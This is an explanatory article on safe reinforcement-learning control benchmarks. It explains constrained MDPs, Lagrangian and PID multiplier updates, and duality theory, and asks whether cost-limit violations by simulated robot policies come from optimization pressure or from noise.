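# Optimized or accidental? Reading constraint violations in safe reinforcement-learning control benchmarks

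## What counts as a constraint violation in a safe reinforcement-learning benchmark?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number that tracks harm, and a limit on how much harm the finished controller may cause. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, mostly simulated robots that have a task to do and something to avoid. Trained controllers still exceed the limit fairly often. Sometimes this is probably because exceeding it earns reward, and sometimes because training is noisy and imperfect, but the two causes are harder to tell apart than they seem.

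*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of the same name, gives an example. A small spherical robot drives from goal to goal in an arena with twelve hazard zones, which add to its harm score but do not block it. In one plotted episode, a controller trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard method that ignores harm) cut straight through hazards and reached 33 goals. A controller trained with CRPO, which switches to reducing harm whenever its estimate of harm exceeds the limit, drove around most of the hazards and reached 31.

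The evidence that the shortcuts increase reward is mixed. Two extra goals in one episode suggest that they do, as does a comparison of averages over ten training runs, in which PPO had a reward of 36.6 and a harm score of 100.4, while CRPO had 33.2 and 24.8. But another constrained method, FOCOPS, had a reward of 37.2 and a harm score of 25.1. Ten runs give averages accurate to within about 5% on this task, so FOCOPS matched PPO's reward with a quarter of the harm. Most of PPO's hazard crossings may therefore have added almost no reward. The hazards lay on the way, and nothing in PPO's training discouraged driving over them. To show that a crossing happened because it increases reward, one would have to know how much reward the robot would have received by going around, and whether training would have produced fewer crossings if they had added less reward.

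### The constrained problem

The controller is called a policy. It is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into a probability for each possible action. An episode is one attempt at the task from a fresh start, often 1,000 time steps long. At every step the simulator gives a reward $r_t$ and a separate cost $c_t$, which is the benchmark's signal of unsafe behaviour (the "harm score" above is its total). The return is the total reward of an episode, or the average of that total over many episodes. The cost limit, $d$, is the largest total cost the designer will accept; papers also call it the budget, threshold or bound. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, so the ten runs above used the same method with ten different seeds.

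These pieces fit together in a constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed it as the standard formalism for the field. They write the problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d,$$

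where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the episodes that the policy $\pi$ could produce, each weighted by its probability.

The constraint applies only to the policy's average cost, so a single unsafe step or high-cost episode does not violate it. When $d = 25$, policies with expected costs of 0 and 24.9 are equally acceptable, and only return determines which is better. CRPO's cost of 24.8 in the hazard arena is therefore allowed, even if training produced every one of those crossings because it earned reward. If incurring more cost would increase return, the best policy has an expected cost of $d$, and one that stops at 5 gets less return than it could.

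Ray and colleagues defend using a threshold by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which further reductions no longer make the system usefully safer. This describes a speed limit fairly well, but it fits less well with a robot that is allowed to spend 25 steps of every 1,000 in a danger zone. The number 25 looks more like a convention than a judgement about safety.

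### Average, probability and every-step limits

A limit on average cost is one choice among several. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven kinds of constraint. Some cap a probability, for instance the chance that the robot enters an unsafe state even once. A looser version caps the chance of a costly episode:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t > C\Big] \le \delta,$$

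with the designer choosing both the cost $C$ and the tolerated probability $\delta$. Stricter than either is a limit at every time step, which requires $c_t \le \xi$ for all $t$ with probability 1, for some fixed $\xi$. It leaves no room for bad luck.

Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, and its total cost is 10 in 90% of episodes and 150 in the other 10%. Its expected cost is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 150 = 24$, so it satisfies an average limit of 25. The same policy would fail if at most 5% of episodes were allowed to cost more than 25, since 10% of its episodes do. If no unsafe steps were allowed, it would fail in every episode. "Violation" can therefore refer to a time step, an episode, or the average over episodes, and each use of the word should specify which.

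With 1,000-step episodes, a policy can meet an average cost limit of 25 even if every step is unsafe in one episode out of 40, provided the other 39 have no cost. A policy can also pass the 5% rule but exceed the average limit. If 96% of its episodes have no cost and the remaining 4% have a cost of 1,000, its average cost is 40.

An average limit can sometimes guarantee a probability limit. The probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, and Wachi and colleagues describe how researchers use this inequality to replace a probability limit with an average limit, which is easier to handle. This works when $d$ is a small fraction, such as 0.05. At $d = 25$ it guarantees only that the probability of at least one unsafe step is below 25, which is true of every probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable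 choice of cost can make an average limit imply a probability limit, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

These distinctions disappear when the cost limit is 0, because any cost is then a violation. Costs in these benchmarks are never negative, so an expected total of 0 means that, with probability 1, no cost occurs. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to 0 on tasks where most papers allow 25, and reports the probability of a safe episode.

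### How the benchmarks count

Safety Gym, the benchmark that Ray and colleagues released in 2019, has three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo") and three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box). Each combination comes in two levels of clutter, making 18 environments with costs. The simulator changes the layout at the start of each episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorizing a route. The cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, however many things the robot touches at once. An interaction counts as unsafe only if the designer has connected it to the cost signal. The easier Goal tasks, for example, contain a vase that the robot can hit without incurring a cost, and the successor benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium, does the same.

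Safety Gym sets no limit. Ray and colleagues leave that to the human designer, and in their own experiments they used $d = 25$, which is 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode. They ran three seeds per environment. When comparing methods, they require an average violation of zero, or "within noise of zero", but don't quantify the noise. They rank every policy that fails the constraint below every policy that meets it, so the amount of noise allowed can greatly affect a policy's rank.

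The benchmark's violation score requires some allowance for random scatter because it counts only costs above the limit $d$. Each training run's violation is the amount by which its average cost exceeds $d$, or zero if there is no excess. With a limit of 25, two seeds with average costs of 20 and 30 have violations of 0 and 5, which average 2.5 even though the mean cost is exactly 25. A small positive score, such as the 0.026 of PPO-Lagrangian (a constrained version of PPO) on a scale where plain PPO scores 1, therefore cannot show by itself that an incentive caused the violations.

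*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym, adding more robots and a set of running tasks in which a robot gets more reward for moving faster but incurs a cost of 1 on every step above a speed limit. These tasks make the conflict between reward and safety explicit, whereas in a hazard arena it depends on where the hazards lie. Ji, Zhang and colleagues kept the limit of 25 and marked each result as a breach or compliance by its average cost over ten iterations and multiple seeds. By that rule, TRPO-Lagrangian (another constrained method) breached the limit on the HalfCheetah running task with an average cost of 25.23, exceeding it by about a quarter of one unsafe step per episode.

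Averaging can also hide a large violation. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms kept average episode cost within the limit on the running tasks. But their table for single robots has four averages above the limit of 25, including 59.85 for TRPO-Lagrangian on the Humanoid. The statement holds only if one also averages across the six running tasks, which brings TRPO-Lagrangian down to 24.4.

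CRAX uses the same limit of 25 but more repetition, with ten seeds and 128 evaluation episodes for the final policy. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its average cost stays below 25, so FOCOPS, with 25.1 in the hazard arena, counts as unsafe. Their scheme differs from Safety Gym's in two ways. First, several of the costs are graded, so that the middle of a hazard costs more than its edge. Second, episodes run from 200 steps in an arm-reaching task to 2,000 in others, so $d = 25$ allows an average cost per step of 0.125 in the shortest episodes and 0.0125 in the longest. The policy with the highest return need not exceed the limit. On the easiest level of two CRAX tasks, even unconstrained PPO finished below 25, so a violation there would need some explanation other than an incentive to exceed the limit.

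Both successors also define the constraint with discounting, which gives later costs less weight, but report undiscounted totals. A steady cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps, but only to about 2.5 with the discount factor of 0.99 that both papers use in training. Taken literally, a discounted limit of 25 would therefore allow a policy with a steady cost to reach an undiscounted total of about 250. Since the undiscounted total determines what gets marked as unsafe, it is the sensible measure of violations.

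*SGPC* (2026) still follows the convention, using a default limit of 25 on Safety-Gymnasium, though it also tries limits of 15 and 5. It runs 100 test episodes for each of five seeds. Even a well-measured average doesn't show how long an agent stays unsafe at a stretch. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two paths with similar total cost, one of which has a much longer unbroken run of unsafe steps.

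*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark from control engineering. Its systems are a cart that balances a pole and a quadrotor drone that moves in one or two dimensions, and the task is to hold steady or follow a path. (Control engineers use "cost" for the tracking error a controller should minimize, roughly the reward with its sign flipped.) Constraints apply to the state, such as position or angle, and to the input, such as motor thrust. They take the form $c^j(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{u}_i) \le 0$ at every step $i$, with no budget for violations. Yuan and colleagues report the fraction of time a controller violates the constraints, and their software can also inject repeatable disturbances.

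Two of their experiments show how differently violations can relate to reward. In one drone task, the permitted region is narrower than the path the drone has to follow, so perfect tracking requires a violation and the task design creates an incentive to commit one. In the cart-pole task, the relationship seems to be reversed. Plain PPO has no built-in way to handle constraints, yet its violations fell during training. Its early violations most likely came from a lack of skill, since a controller that cannot yet balance the pole does badly on both reward and constraints.

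### Noise and optimized violation

Noise here means random variation that does not depend on how much reward a violation brings. A reshuffled layout may put a hazard in the robot's path. The policy samples its actions at random, so the same robot in the same spot may hit a hazard once and miss it the next time. Training with a different random seed may produce a policy that violates the constraint more or less often. Measured violations also vary because every test has a finite number of episodes.

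The measurement part can be surprisingly large. The policy from the earlier example has a cost of 10 in most episodes and 150 in one out of ten, so its true average of 24 satisfies the limit of 25. A ten-episode test has about a 26% chance of including two or more high-cost episodes, and two raise the measured average to 38. Adding episodes reduces this problem slowly. With 128 episodes, the measured average is typically within about 4 of the true one, but it still exceeds 25 roughly 40% of the time because the true average is so close to the limit.

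An optimized violation is one that training made more frequent because it raised the quantity being trained on. For PPO that quantity is the return. For many constrained methods it is the return minus a cost penalty whose weight changes during training. The definition is causal, meaning that if violations had raised that quantity less, fewer would have remained after training. A single hazard crossing is not enough to establish this, since an optimized crossing and an unlucky one may look identical on the plot. Violations can also have causes other than noise and optimization. A method that systematically underestimates cost can overshoot the limit in every run, which isn't random and doesn't necessarily raise the quantity being trained on.

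An optimized violation is not necessarily intended. PPO never received the cost signal in the hazard arena, so its policy could not have aimed to exceed a cost limit, even if every crossing had earned reward. Showing that a policy pursues a violation as a goal requires different evidence.

Three patterns in benchmark results might indicate that violations were optimized rather than accidental. First, costs may cluster at the limit, as they would if training had pushed each policy to use as much of the allowed cost as it could. In the CRAX hazard arena, for example, five constrained methods ended with average costs between 24.8 and 25.2. Second, violations may rise with reward, so that the policies or episodes that exceed the limit also get more reward. Third, the same kind of violation may recur when a method is trained with different seeds, which independent accidents would be unlikely to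 produce.

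## Why does constrained training drive a policy to its cost limit?

When exceeding the cost limit $d$ would bring more return, the best policy within the limit has an average cost equal to $d$. The most common constrained methods also push the average towards $d$, since they strengthen the penalty on cost when the average is above $d$ and weaken it when the average is below. A small example shows how this works, and why a policy that obeys its limit can still show patterns that look like evidence against it.

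Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The fast route crosses hazards and has a return of 10 and a cost of 40. The slow route avoids most of them and has a return of 6 and a cost of 10. If average cost is limited to $d = 25$, always taking the fast route violates the limit, while always taking the slow route stays 15 below it. A policy that randomly takes the fast route in a fraction $p$ of episodes has an expected return of $6 + 4p$ and an expected cost of $10 + 30p$. The expected cost stays within the limit as long as $p$ is at most 1/2, so the best policy takes each route half the time, with an average return of 8 and an average cost of 25.

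This takes one line of algebra because there are only two routes. A benchmark robot has countless possible paths, so its training method has to find the right balance by trial and error.

### The Lagrangian

The usual approach is to combine return and cost into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty per unit of cost. This approach is much older than deep reinforcement learning. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) subtracted $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward at each step and solved the resulting problem as if it had no constraint.

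For a constant $\lambda$, training works as usual except that the reward at each step is $r_t - \lambda c_t$. The remaining term, $\lambda d$, is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Each unit of cost reduces the reward by $\lambda$ whether the episode's total is 3 or 300, and the limit $d$ affects learning only by determining how $\lambda$ changes.

In the two-route example, the Lagrangian is $10 - 15\lambda$ for the fast route and $6 + 15\lambda$ for the slow one:

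| $\lambda$ | Fast route | Slow route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | fast |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 7.5 | fast |
| 4/30 (about 0.133) | 8 | 8 | tie |
| 0.2 | 7 | 9 | slow |

Beutler and Ross proved that neither the cost nor the reward of the best policy increases as $\lambda$ rises. Here both drop only once, at $\lambda = 4/30$.

A designer could pick $\lambda$ by hand but, as Ray and colleagues point out, cannot work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a penalty may prevent the policy from learning anything. Lagrangian methods therefore adjust $\lambda$ during training.

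### How training adjusts the multiplier

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its average cost.
2. Raise $\lambda$ if the average cost is above $d$, or lower it if the average is below $d$, but never below zero.
3. Update the policy with a standard method such as PPO, using reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

The simplest rule for the second step is gradient descent on the Lagrangian. Its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C(\pi) - d)$, so a descent step with step size $\eta$ gives

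$$\lambda_{k+1} = \big(\lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)_+,$$

where $k$ counts the updates and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero.

Suppose that $\eta = 0.001$, that $\lambda$ starts at 0, and that the policy update always finds the best route for the current $\lambda$. The first nine policies all take the fast route. Each has a cost of 40, 15 above the limit, and so raises $\lambda$ by 0.015. This brings $\lambda$ to 0.135, slightly above 4/30, and the next policy takes the slow route. Its cost of 10 is 15 below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls to 0.12 and the next policy takes the fast route again. The two routes then alternate forever. Averaged over the sequence of policies, the cost approaches 25 and the return approaches 8, but no single policy has a cost near 25.

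Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this. If training keeps updating $\lambda$ and always acts on the best policy for its current value, then the long-run average satisfies the constraint with probability 1, and the average reward is within a margin proportional to $\eta$ of the best possible. They stress that the guarantee doesn't cover the policy at any particular update, so one can't stop training and assume that the current policy is close to optimal. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) develops methods meant to make the final policy itself converge.

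In practice the alternation is less abrupt, because PPO changes the policy a little at a time. The probability of taking the fast route drifts up or down instead of jumping between 0 and 1, and it can settle near 1/2. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) describes the standard arrangement as fast updates to the policy and slower ones to the multiplier. Because the multiplier changes slowly, many policies may violate the limit before $\lambda$ has risen far enough to stop them.

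*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats constrained training as a control problem. It calls the cost limit a "setpoint", the control engineer's term for a value that a system should maintain, like the temperature on a thermostat. Learning from reward pushes cost up and $\lambda$ pushes it down. Under the gradient rule, $\lambda$ is essentially a running sum of past excesses over the limit. Engineers call this integral control, and it tends to overshoot because the sum keeps growing while cost is above $d$, even if cost is already falling quickly.

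Stooke and colleagues add two terms that respond faster. With $\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ for the current excess, their rule is

$$I_k = (I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)_+, \qquad \partial_k = \big(J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1})\big)_+,$$

$$\lambda_k = \big(K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big)_+.$$

The proportional term, with strength $K_P$, responds to the excess cost in the current batch and damps the swings. The integral term, $K_I I_k$, is the same running sum as before. The derivative term, $K_D \partial_k$, raises $\lambda$ when cost is rising, even if cost is still below the limit, and does nothing when cost is falling. Setting $K_P = K_D = 0$ leaves only the gradient rule. Stooke and colleagues tested cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 on a button-pressing task with the four-legged Doggo robot. Costs oscillated under the gradient rule, and adding the proportional term damped the oscillations.

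The proportional and derivative terms change how the cost reaches the limit but not its final value. Once the average cost is steady at $d$, both terms are zero and the integral term supplies all of $\lambda$ (4/30 in the example). Stooke and colleagues compare $d$ with the undiscounted total cost, so training pushes the same quantity that benchmarks report toward $d$.

This makes $d$ more of a target than a ceiling. If the robot always takes the slow route, its cost of 10 is within the limit, but $\lambda$ then falls until the fast route becomes worthwhile again. A designer who thought of 25 as the most harm they could tolerate might be surprised that training pushes the cost up from 10 toward 25.

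### Complementary slackness

The downward adjustment stops only when $\lambda$ reaches zero. The gradient rule therefore has two possible resting points. Either cost equals $d$ and $\lambda$ has no reason to move, or $\lambda$ is zero and cost is at or below $d$. In symbols, if $\pi^*$ is the best policy within the limit and $\lambda^*$ is the matching multiplier,

$$\lambda^*\,\big(J_C(\pi^*) - d\big) = 0.$$

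This condition is called complementary slackness. If the limit in the example were 50, the robot could always take the fast route at a cost of 40. The limit would not bind, so $\lambda$ would be 0 and training would not drive the cost up to 50. The same should hold for the two easy CRAX tasks where even unconstrained PPO finished below the limit.

So far this shows only where the updates would stop. Showing that the condition also holds for the best policy requires a zero duality gap. For any $\lambda \ge 0$, the highest achievable value of $L$ is at least the return of the best compliant policy, because that policy has $J_C \le d$ and so the last term of its Lagrangian is never negative. Every $\lambda$ therefore gives an upper bound on the return of a compliant policy. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the best compliant policy's return.

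In the table above, the larger of the two values in each row is the bound for that $\lambda$. The lowest bound is 8, at $\lambda = 4/30$. The best mixture also has a return of 8, so there is no gap when the robot can randomize between routes. If it had to keep to one route, the best compliant return would be 6 and the lowest bound would still be 8, leaving a gap of 2.

Before his 1999 book set out the constrained framework, Eitan Altman studied the problem as a pair of linear programs. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* showed that, under suitable conditions, there is no gap between their optimal values. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved a version for continuous states and actions, which is closer to robot control. The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one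 policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). In the two-route example, this requires $d > 10$.

The proof uses the return–cost frontier, which is the highest return achievable at each level of cost. For any two policies and any choice of weights, there is a third policy whose expected return and cost are the weighted averages of theirs. The frontier is therefore concave, meaning it can't fall below a straight line between two of its points. Concavity and Slater's condition together make the duality gap zero.

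Complementary slackness then takes one more line. Write $P^*$ for the return of the best compliant policy. With no gap, $P^*$ is also the highest value of $L$ at $\lambda^*$, so

$$P^* \ge L(\pi^*, \lambda^*) = P^* + \lambda^*\,\big(d - J_C(\pi^*)\big).$$

The last term can't be positive, or the right-hand side would exceed $P^*$. It can't be negative either, since $\lambda^* \ge 0$ and $J_C(\pi^*) \le d$. So it must be zero.

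Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small for neural networks that can closely approximate any policy, including randomized ones. But they note that the networks used in practice mostly can't, since they typically output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. For example, a robot that draws its steering angle from a single bell curve can't easily choose between a hard left and a hard right without sometimes driving straight ahead. So the theory is a good guide to the target of training, but a real policy may be unable to reach that target exactly.

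At $\lambda = 4/30$ both routes have the same value, so every mixture of them does too, including the one that always takes the fast route and violates the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general point that knowing the right multiplier isn't enough to find the right policy, because many policies tie and only some of them solve the original problem. In the example, requiring the cost to equal 25 singles out the half-and-half mixture. An optimal policy needs fairly little randomness, though. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that doesn't randomize. With a single limit, that means randomizing between two actions in at most one state.

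### The multiplier as a price

At the best policy, $\lambda$ measures how much return one more unit of allowed cost would bring. For limits between 10 and 40, the best return in the two-route example is

$$R(d) = 6 + \tfrac{4}{30}\,(d - 10),$$

so raising the limit from 25 to 26 raises the return from 8 to about 8.13. The slope of the frontier is 4/30, the same as $\lambda$. This is no coincidence. If extra cost brought more return than its price, the policy would improve its objective by incurring more, and cost would rise. If it brought less, cost would fall. The two can balance only when price and slope are equal.

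The slope therefore indicates how strong the incentive is to exceed the limit. Spoor and colleagues estimated frontiers for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks by training policies with 25 constant multipliers from 0.1 to 10. The frontiers' shapes differed a lot between tasks, and within a task, the slope changed with the cost limit. A limit of 25 can be very restrictive in one task and almost irrelevant in another, so the same excess over 25 may reflect quite different incentives.

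Raw multipliers aren't comparable across tasks, however. Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies $\lambda$ by the same constant but leaves the best policy unchanged. If the two routes had returns of 100 and 60, $\lambda$ would be 40/30 and the robot would still take each route half the time.

### Tempting policies

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the incentive to break a limit. A policy is tempting if its return is strictly higher than that of the best policy that obeys the limit, and a problem is tempting if such a policy exists. In the example, every policy that takes the fast route more than half the time is tempting. The problem stops being tempting if the limit $d$ is raised to 40 or more.

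Liu and colleagues prove two lemmas about tempting policies and use them to argue that corrupting what the robot senses can easily make the best policies violate their constraints.

Their first lemma is that every tempting policy violates the average limit. If a tempting policy obeyed the limit, it would be a compliant policy with a higher return than the best compliant policy, which is a contradiction.

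The lemma follows almost directly from the definition, but it doesn't imply that every policy that violates the limit is tempting. A robot that gets stuck in a hazard might have a return of 0 and a cost of 500, and no training method would favour that policy. So a violation alone is not evidence of temptation. One also has to compare the policy's return with the best return available within the limit, which is usually unknown.

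The second lemma is that the optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost of exactly $d$. To prove it, suppose instead that the best compliant policy had an expected cost $c^*$ below $d$. Take any tempting policy. By the first lemma, its expected cost $c'$ is above $d$. Now build a new policy that tosses a biased coin at the start of each episode, follows the tempting policy with probability

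$$\alpha = \frac{d - c^*}{c' - c^*},$$

and follows the supposed best policy otherwise. The expected cost of this mixture is exactly $d$, so it obeys the limit. But its return is a weighted average of the two returns, and the tempting policy's return is higher, so the mixture does better than the policy that was supposed to be best. The assumption must be false.

If the slow route is the supposed best policy and the fast route is the tempting one, then $\alpha = (25 - 10)/(40 - 10) = 1/2$, and the mixture has a return of 8 instead of 6.

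The second lemma requires the policy to remember the coin toss for the whole episode, whereas an ordinary policy chooses its action from the current state alone. Liu and colleagues therefore prove the lemma for a larger class of policies, with an extra input that stores the result of the toss. They add that this input is often unnecessary, because in most environments some ordinary policy has a cost of exactly $d$. That argument seems too weak on its own, since such a policy may not be the best one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a stronger reason for problems with finitely many states and actions and discounted totals. Any policy, even one with memory, has a memoryless counterpart that takes each action in each state equally often, and so has the same expected return and cost. Using only ordinary policies matters mainly when the network can't represent the randomization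 this counterpart needs.

Second, the lemma concerns expected cost over many episodes. It puts no bound on the cost of any one episode.

Both lemmas describe the constrained problem itself and do not involve $\lambda$, so they also apply to methods such as CRPO that enforce the limit differently, to the extent that those methods find a policy close to the best one. The second lemma concerns only the best policy, so an imperfectly trained policy can end up on either side of $d$.

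### A compliant policy that shows all three patterns

The half-and-half policy is the best possible solution to the two-route problem, and it satisfies the limit exactly as the designer wrote it, but its record would look suspicious.

The policy's average cost is 25, which is exactly the limit. Individual episodes cost either 10 or 40, so the clustering appears only in the averages. Half of the episodes exceed 25, and those have a return of 10 while the others have a return of 6, so episode-level violations correlate perfectly with higher return. Every well-trained seed does the same, because taking each route half the time is the only way to get an average return of 8 within the limit. Because its true average is at the limit, the policy would also fail nearly half of all 100-episode tests by chance.

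These episode-level violations are optimized, because training keeps them only for their return. If the fast route had a return of 5, the slow route would be better on both return and cost, and a well-trained policy would never take the fast one. With a return of 8 instead of 10, $\lambda$ would settle at 2/30 instead of 4/30, but the best policy would still take the fast route half the time. As long as the fast route has a higher return, the two routes' costs and the limit determine how often the best policy takes it. Lowering the limit to $d = 16$ reduces the fast route's share to 20%.

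A designer who cares about individual episodes could limit them directly, for instance by allowing at most 5% to cost more than 25. The best policy would then take the fast route in 5% of episodes, for an average return of 6.2 and an average cost of 11.5. This is much safer, but the policy still uses the full 5% allowance. Paternain and colleagues tested a similar setup in a grid world with a short path over an unsafe bridge and a detour over a safe one. They required the agent to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability, and it learned to take the safe one. If the shorter path has a higher return, though, the best policy still crosses the unsafe bridge in 1% of episodes.

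The patterns can therefore show that training favoured violations in individual episodes without showing that the policy exceeded its limit on average. Suppose a policy takes the fast route 70% of the time. Its average return of 8.8 is attractive, but its average cost of 31 violates the limit. Its violating episodes have the same return advantage of 4 as the compliant policy's, and they would also recur in every seed if its training method had a consistent bias. Telling the two policies apart requires measuring average cost precisely enough to distinguish 31 from 25.

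## What does it show when costs cluster at the limit?

Costs can cluster at the limit $d = 25$ in two ways. The average costs of whole training runs may all end up near 25, or many single episodes may have costs of 25 or just under. Constrained training almost automatically brings the averages close to the limit, so their clustering is weak evidence of whether a policy is good or bad. Clustering of single episodes would be more surprising, because most benchmark policies have neither the information nor the incentive to stop at 25.

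### Averages of whole runs

The frontier study by Spoor and colleagues also tested whether average cost follows the limit. They used four tasks in which a point robot navigates among hazards (Circle, Goal, Button and Push) and four running tasks with a speed limit. The navigation tasks had cost limits of 10 and 25, and the running tasks had cost limits of 25 and 400. For each limit, they trained PPO in three ways: with the gradient rule for $\lambda$, with the PID rule (minus its derivative term), and with a constant $\lambda$ estimated from an earlier sweep to make cost equal the limit. With ten seeds per setting, the experiment and the sweep together took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

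The table gives the average cost over the last 5% of training, with the lower limit's result before the slash.

| Task | Limits | Constant $\lambda$ | Gradient rule | PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 / 25 | 3.9 / 4.8 | 9.6 / 19.9 | 4.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 / 25 | 8.5 / 25.5 | 9.1 / 25.5 | 27.5 / 30.8 |
| Button | 10 / 25 | 11.4 / 14.1 | 7.8 / 26.7 | 15.6 / 24.9 |
| Push | 10 / 25 | 11.9 / 28.1 | 8.9 / 25.4 | 10.7 / 20.4 |
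| Hopper | 25 / 400 | 6.3 / 429 | 24.5 / 358 | 26.6 / 347 |
| Walker2d | 25 / 400 | 3.0 / 410 | 22.6 / 382 | 29.8 / 418 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 / 400 | 4.8 / 284 | 22.3 / 315 | 16.8 / 387 |
| Ant | 25 / 400 | 0.5 / 506 | 27.8 / 323 | 18.6 / 377 |

Under the gradient rule, cost rose with the limit on all eight tasks. Across the navigation tasks, it averaged 8.8 with a limit of 10 and 24.4 with a limit of 25. Cost followed the limit less closely under the PID rule, and on Goal it ended at 27.5 when the limit was 10.

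The constant multipliers serve as a control group because they don't react to cost during training. On the running tasks with a limit of 25, they produced costs between 0.5 and 6.3. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of the constants' misses to smoothing in the estimated frontiers, so the constants may have been slightly off. Even a small error in a constant can put the cost far from the limit. In the two-route example, the cost is 10 when $\lambda$ is just above 4/30 and 40 when it is just below.

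Something similar probably happened on HalfCheetah with the cost limit of 400. Cost on this task can range from 0 to 1,000. The ten seeds had a mean of 284 and a standard deviation of 428, which is close to the largest possible for that mean. Roughly three runs must have exceeded the speed limit almost constantly while the other seven almost never did, so none had a cost near 284.

So most of the clustering comes from the feedback between cost and $\lambda$. For the gradient rule, one can show this by adding up $K$ successive updates. If $\lambda$ never hits zero along the way,

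$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)=\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K}.$$

Once $\lambda$ stays within a narrow range, the right-hand side shrinks as $K$ grows, so the average cost must approach $d$. In the two-route example, $\lambda$ eventually varies by only 0.015, so the average over any 100 updates is within 0.15 of the limit, even though every policy costs 10 or 40. Averages over the last stretch of training, like those in the table, can therefore equal the limit when no individual policy does. CRAX instead evaluates the final policy, so its five hazard-arena averages between 24.8 and 25.2 are somewhat better evidence that policies settled there. Each is still an average over ten seeds, however.

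The equation holds for bad policies as well as good ones. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the training settings in CRAX, the costs of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and FOCOPS stayed close to the limit in most configurations, while return varied widely. On the Push task, tightening the cap on how far one PPO update can move the policy raised the returns of three constrained methods from 25–34 to about 81. A policy can evidently use its whole cost allowance and still get less than half of the available return.

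Clustering at the limit suggests that training on reward keeps pushing cost up. Without that pressure, $\lambda$ would fall to zero and cost could stay below $d$, by complementary slackness. Clustering is therefore evidence that some of the unsafe steps are optimized. It is not evidence of an optimized violation of the average limit, because an average cost of 25 complies with a limit of 25.

A cluster at 25 could also be a coincidence, if the task happens to produce about 25 unsafe steps whatever the limit. Changing the limit tests this. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and report that it adapted to each on every task. Tightening the limit by 10 reduced return by much more than loosening it by 10 increased it.

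### Costs far below the limit

On the easiest versions of Humanoid Height (moving forward under a low ceiling) and Walker Pathway (stepping between hazards), none of the four constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked exceeded the cost limit of 25 at any point in training. Plain PPO also ended below the limit, so Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the limit doesn't bind on these tasks.

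Whether a limit binds depends on the policy with the highest return, though, and PPO may not have found that policy. Tomilin and colleagues also trained SAC (soft actor-critic), a method that reuses stored experience and favours some randomness in its actions. Without a constraint, SAC's cost exceeded 25 on Humanoid Height. This makes PPO's low cost only weak evidence that exceeding the limit couldn't increase return. It doesn't prove that the limit binds there, because SAC's policy may not be the best one either.

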